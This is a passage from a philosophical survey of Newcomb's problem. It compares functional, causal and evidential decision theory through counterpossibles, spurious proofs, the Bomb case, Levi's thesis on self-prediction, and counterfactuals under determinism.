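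If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, it can no more return a different output for the same input than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal something other than 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has satisfactorily explained how to reason with counterpossibles, and that this is the main drawback of their theory. They think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, and they may stop once they find a contradiction. The agent has to keep reasoning about an output even if the agent knows it is impossible.

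Schwarz makes a similar point about proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If the agent supposed in this way that her procedure took both boxes, she would have to accept that the closed box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also doubts that her degrees of belief would still obey the laws of probability, since she would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that it rules out.

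MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that the closest world where a sum comes out differently might not be much like ours. The laws of physics depend on mathematics, so such a world might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining the supposition by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of her procedure. They say that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how she could learn such a graph from experience.

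### Proofs about the act not taken

An obvious way to make the supposition precise is to use proofs. *5 and 10* explains why this can fail. A computer program has to choose between $5 and $10, and prefers more money. It looks for proofs of what it will get if it takes each amount, then takes the amount with the higher proved payoff. Suppose the first proofs it finds are of these statements:

- If the program takes the $5, it gets $5.
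- If the program takes the $10, it gets $0.

The program takes the $5, which is a bad choice. Both of the statements it proved are then true, because its logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever the if-clause is false.

Such a proof may exist because of Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. In this case, a proof of the two statements would lead the program to take the $5, which would make both true. Logicians call such proofs *spurious*.

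Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler failure. A program can output "High", "Med" or "Low", which pay 3, 2 and 1, but it always outputs "Low". An outside procedure looks for the program's best option by searching for a proof that some output leads to the best payoff. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Med", and therefore that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. It may recommend "Med" on this basis. The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. If it ever proved that it would not choose an option, it would choose that option, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof.

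The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that forms its expectations from a market of bets. A bet on what will happen if the agent takes the $10 is void if it takes the $5, so traders can bet on nonsense without losing money. The agent could settle these bets by occasionally trying each act at random, but it might then do something it can't undo, such as shutting itself off.

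Treating the act as independent of its causes would also help. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* proposed a repair, but a commenter replied that it was "basically CDT" and might fail on other problems the proof method was meant to solve.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes avoiding such suppositions. Its agent is uncertain about its own policy and treats each act it considers as evidence about what similar agents will do. This is a form of evidential decision theory, so it seems likely to have that theory's known difficulty with a hitchhiker who is already in town.

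### Which procedure is "mine"?

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Amsterdam Colloquium, 2024) that functional decision theorists seldom need impossible suppositions. "My decision procedure" can mean the function I actually use, or whichever function I use in the situation we are discussing. Likewise, "if the president were a woman" can be about the man now in office or about who holds the office.

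If an agent uses "my procedure" to mean whichever function she uses, then "if my procedure returned 'pay'" describes something possible, since she might have used a different function. Schwarz had similarly wondered why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. She needs to suppose something impossible, that a particular function returns an output it doesn't return, only if she is certain which function she uses and would still be using it whatever it returned. Kocurek thinks this is rarely true of people but may be true of AI systems that can read their own source code.

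Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of their theory in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They conclude that this version is no easier to apply, because the agent must also suppose that everyone who predicted her old function would have predicted the new one instead. This seems easy to suppose in the case of the driver in the desert, since the face of a traveller with a different procedure would have looked different to her, and she would have judged him differently. It is harder to suppose for two copies of an AI system that are light-years apart, because if one copy had used a different function, the other would presumably have gone on using the old one.

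For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek suggests that we understand the supposition as a change in what words mean. When somebody says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets", we consider a wider use of the word "planet", not a change to the solar system. This reading gives the agent something consistent to reason about. But words can be reinterpreted in countless ways, and Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which of them are reasonable.

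### Erasing what the agent knows

Leong, by contrast, argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that an agent has nothing left to decide if only one act is consistent with what it knows. To get a decision problem back, we erase some of that information until several consistent possibilities remain, and then compare them.

A traveller in town with a perfect driver can work out that he is someone who pays. Suppose we erase both this conclusion and the fact that he is in town. Two consistent stories remain. In one, he is someone who pays, and he loses 50. In the other, he is someone who doesn't, and he loses 1,000,000 in the desert. The stories describe different travellers, so neither requires a function to return something it doesn't return. We still need the response-to-input reading to explain why the driver left the second traveller behind, because he never reached town and so made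 no actual choice there for her to predict.

The method also deals with the choice between $5 and $10. The program forgets that it prefers more money and remembers only that it will take the $5 with some probability *p*. Its expected payoff is

5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*,

which is highest when *p* is zero, so it should take the $10.

It can be hard to decide how much of the agent's knowledge about how she decides to erase. Suppose each act leads to a further choice between a large and a small sum. If she forgets everything about how she decides, she can't tell which sum she would choose later, so the first act has no definite value. Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all the choices together.

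Leong has no general rule for choosing what to erase, and that choice can determine the answer. If the traveller forgets that he is in town, he starts to care about all the ways his journey might have ended. If he forgets only whether he is about to pay, he compares paying in town with keeping his money in town, which a causal decision theorist would say is the right comparison. If the driver predicts perfectly, this comparison is inconsistent, which gives Leong a reason to erase more. That reason no longer applies if the driver is right 99% of the time, because the comparison is then consistent.

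### Mappings that can be built and tested

Functional decision theory also lacks an account of when two things run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines two calculators that are alike except that the second shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and omits it whenever the first shows one. They run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" on both, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" in the country where the second was made. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore none about what the theory recommends.

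A pragmatic version of the theory from 2026, p-FDT, does not try to settle when two algorithms are really the same. It asks only for a mapping between them that somebody can build. If *f* and *g* are the two functions, we need a way *α* of relabelling inputs and a way *β* of relabelling outputs such that

*g*(*α*(*x*)) = *β*(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that matters to the decision. For the calculators, *α* changes nothing and *β* adds or removes a minus sign. An agent then decides in four steps:

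1. Work out which act causal decision theory recommends and how good it can be expected to be.
2. Look for mappings between one's own decision process and other things in the world that are likely to hold.
3. For each mapping, find the policy that would be best if adopting it also fixed what happens at the other end. Weight the result by the probability that the mapping holds, and assume that otherwise the world ignores the policy.
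4. Adopt the best policy found if it beats the causal recommendation. If none does, follow the causal recommendation.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem would otherwise expect the closed box to be empty. If the predictor's simulation of her matches her with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing, which causal decision theory recommends, is worth $1,000. She should take only the closed box if *p* is more than 0.1%.

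The agent looks for mappings with ordinary methods. Identical programs on two machines are an easy case. If the programs differ, she can run both on the same inputs and try hard to find an input for which they give different outputs. She also needs to test a predictor's record, with randomised trials if possible, because the predictor may rely on something other than her reasoning. In MacAskill's example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The agent's choice of policy can't change her nationality, so she finds no useful mapping and takes both boxes.

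MacAskill objects that functional decision theory must switch from two boxes to one at some arbitrary point as a predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated. The pragmatic version does switch, at the point where a usable mapping first appears. It may even switch back, because an agent clever enough to tell whether she is in a simulation would take one box if she is and both if she isn't.

This makes the theory much easier to apply, but the third step still takes the disputed supposition for granted. Even if tests show that a simulation and an agent always agree, a causal decision theorist could accept every result and still take both boxes.

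### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you. If she predicted you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

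According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory you should take Left. If your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. He thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that when you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings the most. In his view, any decision theory should respect this principle.

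As one commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed, the story does not say what the simulation saw. The response-to-input reading needs an input, and the recommendation depends on it. Let *L* be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. The average cost of each policy is then:

| Policy | If the simulation sees no bomb | If the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | *L* ÷ 10²⁴ | *L* ÷ 10²⁴ |
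| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left unless there is a bomb in it | almost nothing | almost exactly $100 |

If the simulation sees no bomb, the sensible policy in the last row is also the best one, so you would take Right on seeing the bomb, knowing that the predictor had made her one mistake. The theory recommends burning only if the simulation, like you, sees a bomb and *L* is less than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who would refuse any sum of money for such a death could follow the theory and take Right.

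MacAskill could easily restore the objection by specifying that the simulation saw the bomb and the note, and by replacing death with a large but limited loss. Other critics have cases of this kind. In Schwarz's, you can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory advises you to refuse, since people who refuse rarely attract blackmail. Schwarz objects that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table," because you are already being blackmailed when you choose.

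In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines that everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. He woke you, and thirty years have passed. According to functional decision theory, you should now cut off your leg, even though nothing you do now could put you back to sleep.

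### One branch or the whole policy

Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that such objections judge a policy by its unluckiest result. A bet at a trillion trillion to one in someone's favour isn't a bad bet just because he loses and knows for certain that he lost. Given the probabilities in MacAskill's story, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb.

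Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. That process gives the probabilities we need to judge a policy. If we say only that one box holds a bomb and the other costs $100, we should pay according to every theory. If we mention the predictor and her error rate, Demski thinks we have to count the cases in which she left no bomb.

The predictor is like an extortionist who encrypts a company's files only if he expects it to pay. A company that never pays will occasionally lose its files because he misjudged it, but it will receive far fewer demands than one that pays. In game theory, players often accept a loss in one branch of a game because their strategy does well across the others.

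However, the gambler has already placed his bet when he loses. In Bomb, the bet is still open when you see the bomb, and you can walk away for $100. The gambler would do the same if the casino let him. Demski would answer that people who walk away at that point are exactly the ones for whom the predictor leaves a bomb. That is correct, but it only gives you a reason to have been someone who wouldn't walk away when the predictor ran her simulation.

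MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities should count at all. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice by your earlier beliefs, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies, convincingly, that the best policy by your earlier beliefs was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too. The two approaches lead to different choices only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she observes something else, as it does when somebody predicts that response.

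Some defenders argue that you can't rule out being the simulation, in which case taking Left would protect the real you. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care about the person outside it. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw largely agrees about selfish agents. Updateless decision theory requires an agent to value its copies' interests as its own, which people may not do.

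Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from premises that the other accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out, though, that causal decision theorists would pay for a chance to bind themselves in advance. They think it is better to act as one would have bound oneself to act, without needing that chance. Bentham's Bulldog replies, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. MacAskill similarly thinks it may be right to become someone who pays the driver and still wrong to pay her.

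### A different question?

These replies suggest that the two sides may be answering different questions. Schwarz points out that when functional decision theory evaluates refusing to pay blackmail, nearly all the value of refusing comes from cases in which no blackmailer appears, so the agent doesn't refuse anything. Yet in English it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse. So the theory evaluates what would happen if she were an agent whose procedure returned "refuse" for a certain input, not what would happen if she refused.

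An agent could choose such a procedure before the predictor examines her. Afterwards, it is less clear that she is still choosing it. Schwarz says elsewhere that by committing yourself in advance to take one box, you turn your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without deciding anything. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* proposes understanding functional decision theory and its relatives as theories of commitment. That would remove much of the conflict with causal decision theorists, who also value commitments. But Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to guide an agent who never made a commitment.

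The driver, who is the predictor, still wants to know what the traveller would do in town, and we answer her by finding out what his procedure returns for that input. It doesn't matter to her whether he could have done anything else, or whether paying is rational. But she needs to know exactly what he will see when he gets there, because a traveller who pays in daylight may not pay at night.

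## The view that there is no proper question to answer

All the readings so far assume that the agent in Newcomb's problem has a real choice. Some people deny this. They may think that the story leaves out something the answer depends on, that nobody could face such a choice, or that an agent who did face it could not use the probabilities in the story. These objections are separate, since an incomplete story need not be impossible, and an agent could face the choice without being able to use the probabilities.

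### Two games in one story

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford argue that people who take one box and people who take both are playing different games. Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

Their argument uses *Bayes nets*, diagrams that break the joint probability of several variables into simpler parts. Here there are two variables, the agent's choice *y* and the prediction *g*, and so there are two ways to do it:

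P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) × P(*g* | *y*),

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g*) × P(*y* | *g*).

Both equations are true of any two variables. The disagreement starts when we specify who controls which part. Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist".

| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| Network | choice → prediction | prediction → choice |
| What the agent sets | The probability of each choice | The probability of each choice given the prediction, which she makes the same for both predictions |
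| What the predictor sets | The probability of each prediction given the choice | The probability of each prediction |
| Best strategy | Take one box | Take both boxes |

Fearful treats the predictor's accuracy as something she can't affect, which leads to the usual argument for taking one box. Realist treats the chance that the predictor expected one-boxing as something she can't affect, which leads to the usual argument for taking both. She sets the probability of her choice to be the same whatever the predictor predicted, so the arrow in her network represents no dependence and we could delete it.

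To show that the games are incompatible, let *α* be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for both choices and more than one half, and let *z* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Agent takes both | Agent takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected both | *αz* | (1 − *α*)(1 − *z*) |
| Predictor expected one | (1 − *α*)*z* | *α*(1 − *z*) |

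In Realist's game, the choice is independent of the prediction, so the two columns must stand in the same ratio in each row. Cross-multiplying gives

*α*²*z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − *α*)²*z*(1 − *z*).

Since *α* is more than one half, this is true only if *z* is 0 or 1. But Realist was supposed to be free to choose any *z*. If she takes both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the prediction, she changes the predictor's accuracy. Its success rates with one-boxing and two-boxing must then add up to 100%, so they can't both be 99%.

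The exception is an agent who simply makes up her mind, so that her *z* is 0 or 1. For her, the clash is over the prediction instead. With a 99% accurate predictor, the chance that it expected one-boxing is 99% if she is certain to take one box and 1% if she is certain to take both. Realist assumed that this chance would stay the same whatever she did. This is the earlier dispute over whether to let the prediction match the choice or hold it fixed.

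Wolpert and Benford think they resolve the paradox without relying on contested ideas such as causation and free will. But a claim about which probabilities an agent can set is already a claim about what would stay the same if she chose differently. A causal decision theorist would deny that an agent who takes one box thereby sets the chance of a full box to 99%.

The proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the perfect predictor a red herring. The proof also doesn't refer to time. They imagine a being who "predicts" the choice afterwards, perhaps by having watched it. Fearful then assumes that the being sees clearly, while Realist has to assume that she can hide her choice completely, which looks foolish. But two-boxers needn't accept the comparison with ordinary prediction, because if the being fills the box after watching the agent choose, her choice causes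 the contents, and she should take one box according to causal decision theory.

According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", because it doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. Once the game is specified, they think there is a unique correct answer. Similarly, "How far is it to the next village?" has a definite answer once we know whether to measure by road or by footpath. They also work out which game an agent should pick if she could choose. If the predictor in Fearful's game is perfect, she should pick Realist's only if the predictor there is more than 99.9% likely to have expected one-boxing, since otherwise the certain million in Fearful's game is at least as good. So if the story is underspecified, that is a reason to ask for more detail rather than give up on the question.

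### Could anyone face this choice?

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, reached the stronger conclusion that the situation people have in mind can't occur. One argument for this considers how the predictor might succeed. If the choice causes the earlier prediction, the agent should take one box. If the predictor cheats by emptying the closed box after the agent reaches for both, she should also take one. If the predictor has only been lucky, she should take both. The puzzle goes away in each case, so it seems to require a predictor who succeeds in some other way.

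But a predictor who studies the agent's character or brain succeeds in none of these ways, and philosophers still disagree about what the agent should do. Such predictors exist, if we don't require too much accuracy; one example is the online program that beats people at rock-paper-scissors. Mackie's conclusion is more plausible for a predictor whose success has no explanation.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks it is a mistake to look for an explanation of the link between the choice and the prediction. Two-boxers often suppose that an earlier state of the agent's brain causes both. Slezak objects that this leaves her time to change her mind, and that a reliable predictor would have foreseen the change. The only brain state sure to match her decision is the decision itself, which comes too late to cause the prediction. He therefore treats the link as science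 fiction, like time travel, and studies its logic instead.

In his view, the agent is really playing against herself, because the predictor only reflects her own decision back at her. He sums up her position in two lines:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". Slezak compares this to the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He concludes that neither act is right, and he denies that the problem is merely underspecified. He also cites Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory and decided late in life that Newcomb's problem was not a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared the problem to Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a loop back to its starting point.

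The contradiction comes from Slezak's first line, which has the agent do the opposite of what the demon predicts. Nothing in Newcomb's problem makes her do this. She doesn't know the prediction. A one-boxer hopes it is right, while a two-boxer would be delighted to prove it wrong but takes both boxes whatever it is. If we replace the first line with "I take both boxes", the second only adds that the demon predicts this, so there is no contradiction. Slezak's two lines do fit the contrarian in the see-through version, where no outcome is consistent if the predictor must forecast what will in fact happen.

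The gap between the earlier brain state and the decision is also less of a problem than Slezak suggests. It gives us reason to expect occasional mistakes, but his own demon is wrong 5% of the time. He also describes how to set up the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a volunteer is aware of deciding, so a computer could fill the second box, or leave it empty, just in time. The signal would have to show which act was coming, not just that the volunteer was about to act. If it did, the computer would be using an earlier brain state, and the volunteer would face what Slezak says is exactly the same choice.

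Even if the predictor is impossible, the agent may not know this. Gallow makes a similar point about oracles whose knowledge of the future is caused by the future. People who think such knowledge is impossible can still accept that it might be rational to take the possibility of having it seriously. An investor in 1700 could have decided well or badly whether to put money into a perpetual-motion machine, although no such machine can work. Likewise, somebody who has watched a predictor succeed a thousand times still has to decide which boxes to take. This doesn't help when the agent herself can see that the story is contradictory. In that case, it may be useful to ask only how she would respond to an input.

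### Prediction and freedom

Some also argue that the agent has no choice to make because the predictor leaves her no freedom. Craig describes several versions of this idea. Don Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made its prediction, the agent can no more choose otherwise than the predictor can go back and predict otherwise. Bar-Hillel and Margalit thought that such a predictor would show that her free choice was an illusion, but that she would have to keep acting as if it were real. The novelist Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes, probably lose the million, and regard this as "a vote, however futile, for free will".

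According to a recent argument on an internet forum, you do not act freely if somebody can predict your act better than chance however hard you try to stop them, so the predictor need not be infallible. Suppose someone bets you $100,000 that he can forecast, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and for a month he is right more than 75% of the time. You had a strong reason to be unpredictable and you failed, so, according to the argument, you weren't choosing freely. If he had forecast only that you would get up, his success wouldn't count against your freedom, because you weren't trying to prove him wrong. On this view, asking what the agent in Newcomb's problem should choose is like asking what a circuit should output after somebody has wired it. If she is free, she can fool the predictor, so she should take both boxes.

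The bet shows that you are bad at behaving randomly, not that you were unable to get out on the left on the days when you got out on the right. If there had been broken glass on the right, you would have used the left. You could also have tossed a coin each morning, and then the forecaster would have had to predict the coin.

In any case, one-boxers want the predictor to be right about them, so they aren't trying to be unpredictable. By the argument's own standard, the predictor's success with them is like the forecast that you would get up, and shows nothing about whether they are free. The advice to take both boxes if she is free also assumes that a free choice would be independent of the prediction. That is Realist's idea of freedom, but Fearful thinks she is free too, because it is up to her how likely she is to take each act.

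### Probabilities for one's own acts

Isaac Levi's objection applies even if the story is complete and the agent is free. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argues that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts while she is deciding between them.

This matters if the predictor's record gives the chance of each choice given the prediction, as Levi takes it to, and not the reverse. To work out the chance of each prediction given her choice, the agent then has to know how likely each prediction is. Suppose that forecasts of both kinds are right 99% of the time, and let *r* be her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Her probability that she will take one box is then

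0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

If she shouldn't have a probability for taking one box, she shouldn't have a value for *r* either, and she can't begin the calculation. Levi concludes that cases like Newcomb's "are not proper decision problems".

Levi argues for his thesis with bets. Suppose an agent prefers red wine to white, and before she orders, someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She can make sure of winning by ordering what she wanted anyway, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10 for the bet. If we measure her degree of belief by the bets she would accept, she is already certain that she will order red. Levi also holds that an act is no longer an option for an agent who is certain she won't do it. White wine is therefore not an option, and neither is any other act she likes less than the best one. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything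 out, since her only options would be the ones they allow. Levi avoids this by denying that she should assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. He admits that she could consistently do so if she didn't use the probabilities to evaluate bets or acts, but he thinks they would then be useless to her.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that offering the bet changes what it is meant to measure, because it gives the agent a new reason to order red. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he imagines that he would still be pounding his pillow at 5 a.m.

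Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the agent's choice. She agrees to trade it at a certain price without any idea whether she will buy or sell it. Say the bet pays $10 if she orders red and the price is $7. If she thinks red is more than 70% likely, she expects to lose money as the seller, and if less, as the buyer. An agent who judges the deal by the worse of the two roles will accept only if her probability is exactly 70%. Since she doesn't know which role she will have, the deal gives her no reason to prefer either wine. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of which role they will have, so the deal is not a practical way to measure anyone's probabilities, but it does give those probabilities a meaning.

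Hájek also rejects other steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and that may be why she is still deliberating. She can also be certain that she will order red and still be able to order white.

He also imagines someone who learns a lot about an agent, forms probabilities for what the agent will do, and then discovers that she is the agent. It would be strange if this discovery forced her to give up those probabilities. Levi could say that her situation has changed because she now has to decide. But she has lost none of her evidence, and if anything she has gained some, because she can notice which way she is leaning.

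Levi's thesis also applies to anything that is correlated with the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent performs, and she thinks that the closed box is 60% likely to be full. By a formula that Rabinowicz gives, her probability of taking one box must be

(0.60 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.602.

If she isn't allowed to have this second probability, she can't have the first. She must then have no view on how likely it is that there is a million dollars in front of her, although a bystander with the same evidence is allowed to have a view.

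However, she often doesn't need a probability for her own act. Most versions of Newcomb's problem specify the chance of a correct prediction given each choice, which is what evidential decision theory needs. Rabinowicz thinks an agent could have these conditional probabilities without having probabilities for the acts themselves, and Levi accepts theories that evaluate acts this way. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the box is full, but it recommends taking both boxes whatever that probability is. So the agent can follow either theory in Newcomb's problem without predicting her own choice.

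She runs into trouble only if she learns enough to work out how likely she is to make each choice. For example, if 99% of the people who make each choice were correctly predicted, and 99% of the forecasts of each kind were correct, then she is 50% likely to take one box. Levi's thesis matters more in cases like the one where a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, because the box that causal decision theory recommends there depends on which one the buyer expects to choose.

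Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the same thesis before Levi, argued that these probabilities have no role in a decision, since an agent picks the act she likes best however likely she is to pick it. Rabinowicz answers that this is no reason to discard an estimate based on good evidence. The estimate may even be useful, because an agent can save time by not thinking much about unattractive options she is very unlikely to choose.

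According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Jeffrey held that agents in Newcomb problems can't regard their choices as causes of what happens, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replies that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. For example, she may know that 80% of people with her background take both boxes, but once she decides to take only one, her decision is much stronger evidence of what she will do than that figure is. She can therefore have beliefs about her act without losing control of it. A one-boxer can agree and still take her own decision to be good evidence of what is in the opaque box.

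### Being certain and still deciding

Vavova thinks that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the thesis. She introduces it as the view that a deliberating agent should not *take into account* evidence about what she is likely to do. This version is easier to defend, since an agent could have a probability for her own act and set it aside while she decides.

*Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper by Hieronymi (2026), argues that someone making a decision needn't set aside a prediction of what she will choose. Philosophers tend to discuss unhappy cases, such as a professor who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he will put it off for ever. Hieronymi looks instead at happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. You may be certain that you will accept a job or marry your partner, but it would be unreasonable to refrain from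 deciding to do so just because you are certain.

She distinguishes the question of whether you *will* do something, which we answer from evidence and could ask about anyone, from the question of whether *to* do it, which you answer by weighing reasons for and against. Answering the first never answers the second. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You may firmly believe them, but you won't go for a walk intentionally until you decide to, and you will decide by thinking about walking, not about the chip.

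Hieronymi answers the objection that in the happy cases you are certain only because you have already decided. In the example, a friend who knows you well is sure that you will adopt a child, and because you trust her judgement, you are sure too. But the decision is a big one, and you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you gradually come to see them that way, you don't need to forget what she told you. If anything, you become more confident that she was right.

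People may think that certainty leaves nothing to decide because they confuse certain outcomes with what Hieronymi calls *impervious* ones, which don't depend on your efforts. A genetic condition might give you a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever you do. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in trying to decide it. In the happy cases, the outcome is certain but depends on your decision. If Hieronymi is right, one step of Levi's argument fails, because an agent who is certain that she will order red wine still has white as an option.

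The same distinction applies to the boxes. However sure the agent is that she will take one box, whether she takes it depends on her decision. On the fixed-prediction reading, the contents of the closed box are more like the genetic condition, because she is unsure of them and can do nothing about them. One-boxers who claim some control over the prediction would say that the contents are not impervious to her decision. Hieronymi's argument allows the agent to ask which side is right, but doesn't settle the answer.

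Even if Levi is right, his thesis applies only to an agent deliberating about her own act. A friend watching her can estimate how likely she is to take one box and how likely that box is to be full, and can ask what she would get by each choice. The agent can ask this herself once she has chosen. If she took one box and later wonders what she would have got by taking both, she is no longer deliberating, and to answer she needs to know what else would have been different.

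## What else would differ if the agent chose otherwise

To hold the prediction fixed, we suppose that the agent chose differently even though the past, or at least the part with the predictor in it, was the same. This is harder to suppose if the laws of nature are *deterministic*, because then the laws and the way the world began together settle everything that happens later, including which boxes she takes. If she had chosen otherwise, either the world would have begun differently or something would have broken the laws.

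### Four claims that can't all be true

Gallow turns this into a puzzle, closely following the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose that our laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that the agent takes one box. Each of these claims then looks true:

- *No miracle*: if she had taken both boxes, nothing would have broken the laws.
- *Same beginning*: if she had taken both boxes, the world would have begun in the same way.
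- *Some difference*: if she had taken both boxes, something that is in fact true would have been false.
- *Combining*: if two things would both have been true had she taken both boxes, then so would anything that necessarily follows from the two together.

Everything that actually happened follows from how the world began and the fact that nothing broke the laws. By *Combining*, all of it would still have happened if she had taken both boxes, which contradicts *Some difference*. A theory of counterfactuals has to reject at least one of the claims.

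| Claim | Who rejects it | What would have happened if she had taken both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No miracle | Lewis | A small miracle would have occurred shortly before her choice |
| Same beginning | Dorr | The past would have differed all the way back, though perhaps only in microscopic detail |
| Some difference | Perhaps some philosophers who think determinism rules out free choice | Nothing would have been different |
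| Combining | Gallow | The laws would have held, and the world would have begun in the same way, but we can't combine these two facts |

Rejecting *Some difference* is the least attractive option, because asking what depends on what would then be pointless, even when explaining an event that nobody chose. Lewis's option also has odd results. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* discusses an example of Dorr's in which Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern during a debate, an exception to the law would have occurred, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. On Dorr's own account, the universe would have begun differently if someone had put the glass there.

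Dorr's account, like Lewis's, doesn't require an ordinary prediction to have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. As McNamara describes it, the past would differ in its "micro-history" but keep its large-scale history. A forecast on a slip of paper, or a million dollars in a box, is a large-scale fact and could stay the same. The exception might be a predictor who calculates her forecast from the exact state of every particle, since she would presumably have reached a different answer if the particles had been arranged differently.

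### Bets on the laws and on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used bets to show that the puzzle matters for decision theory. An agent is nearly certain that a particular deterministic theory is true, and she knows that nothing she does can affect whether it is. She has to bet one way or the other. In McNamara's version, the payoffs are:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for the theory | $1 | $0 |
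| Bet against the theory | $0 | $1 |

She should obviously bet for the theory. But suppose she uses Gibbard and Harper's formula, which weights each outcome by her credence that the act would lead to it, and interprets "would" as Lewis does. If the theory is true and she bets for it, she wins $1. Had she bet against it, a miracle would have occurred, so the theory would have been false and she would also have won $1.

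Suppose she is 99% sure the theory is true, is equally likely to make either bet, and thinks that if the theory is false, it would be false whichever bet she made.

| Actual situation | Her credence | If she bet for the theory | If she bet against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, and she bets for it | 49.5% | $1 | $1 |
| Theory true, and she bets against it | 49.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Theory false | 1% | $0 | $1 |

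Betting for the theory is worth 49.5 cents and betting against it is worth 50.5 cents. However confident she is in the theory, the formula never assigns a higher value to betting for it, because the two bets differ only when the theory is false.

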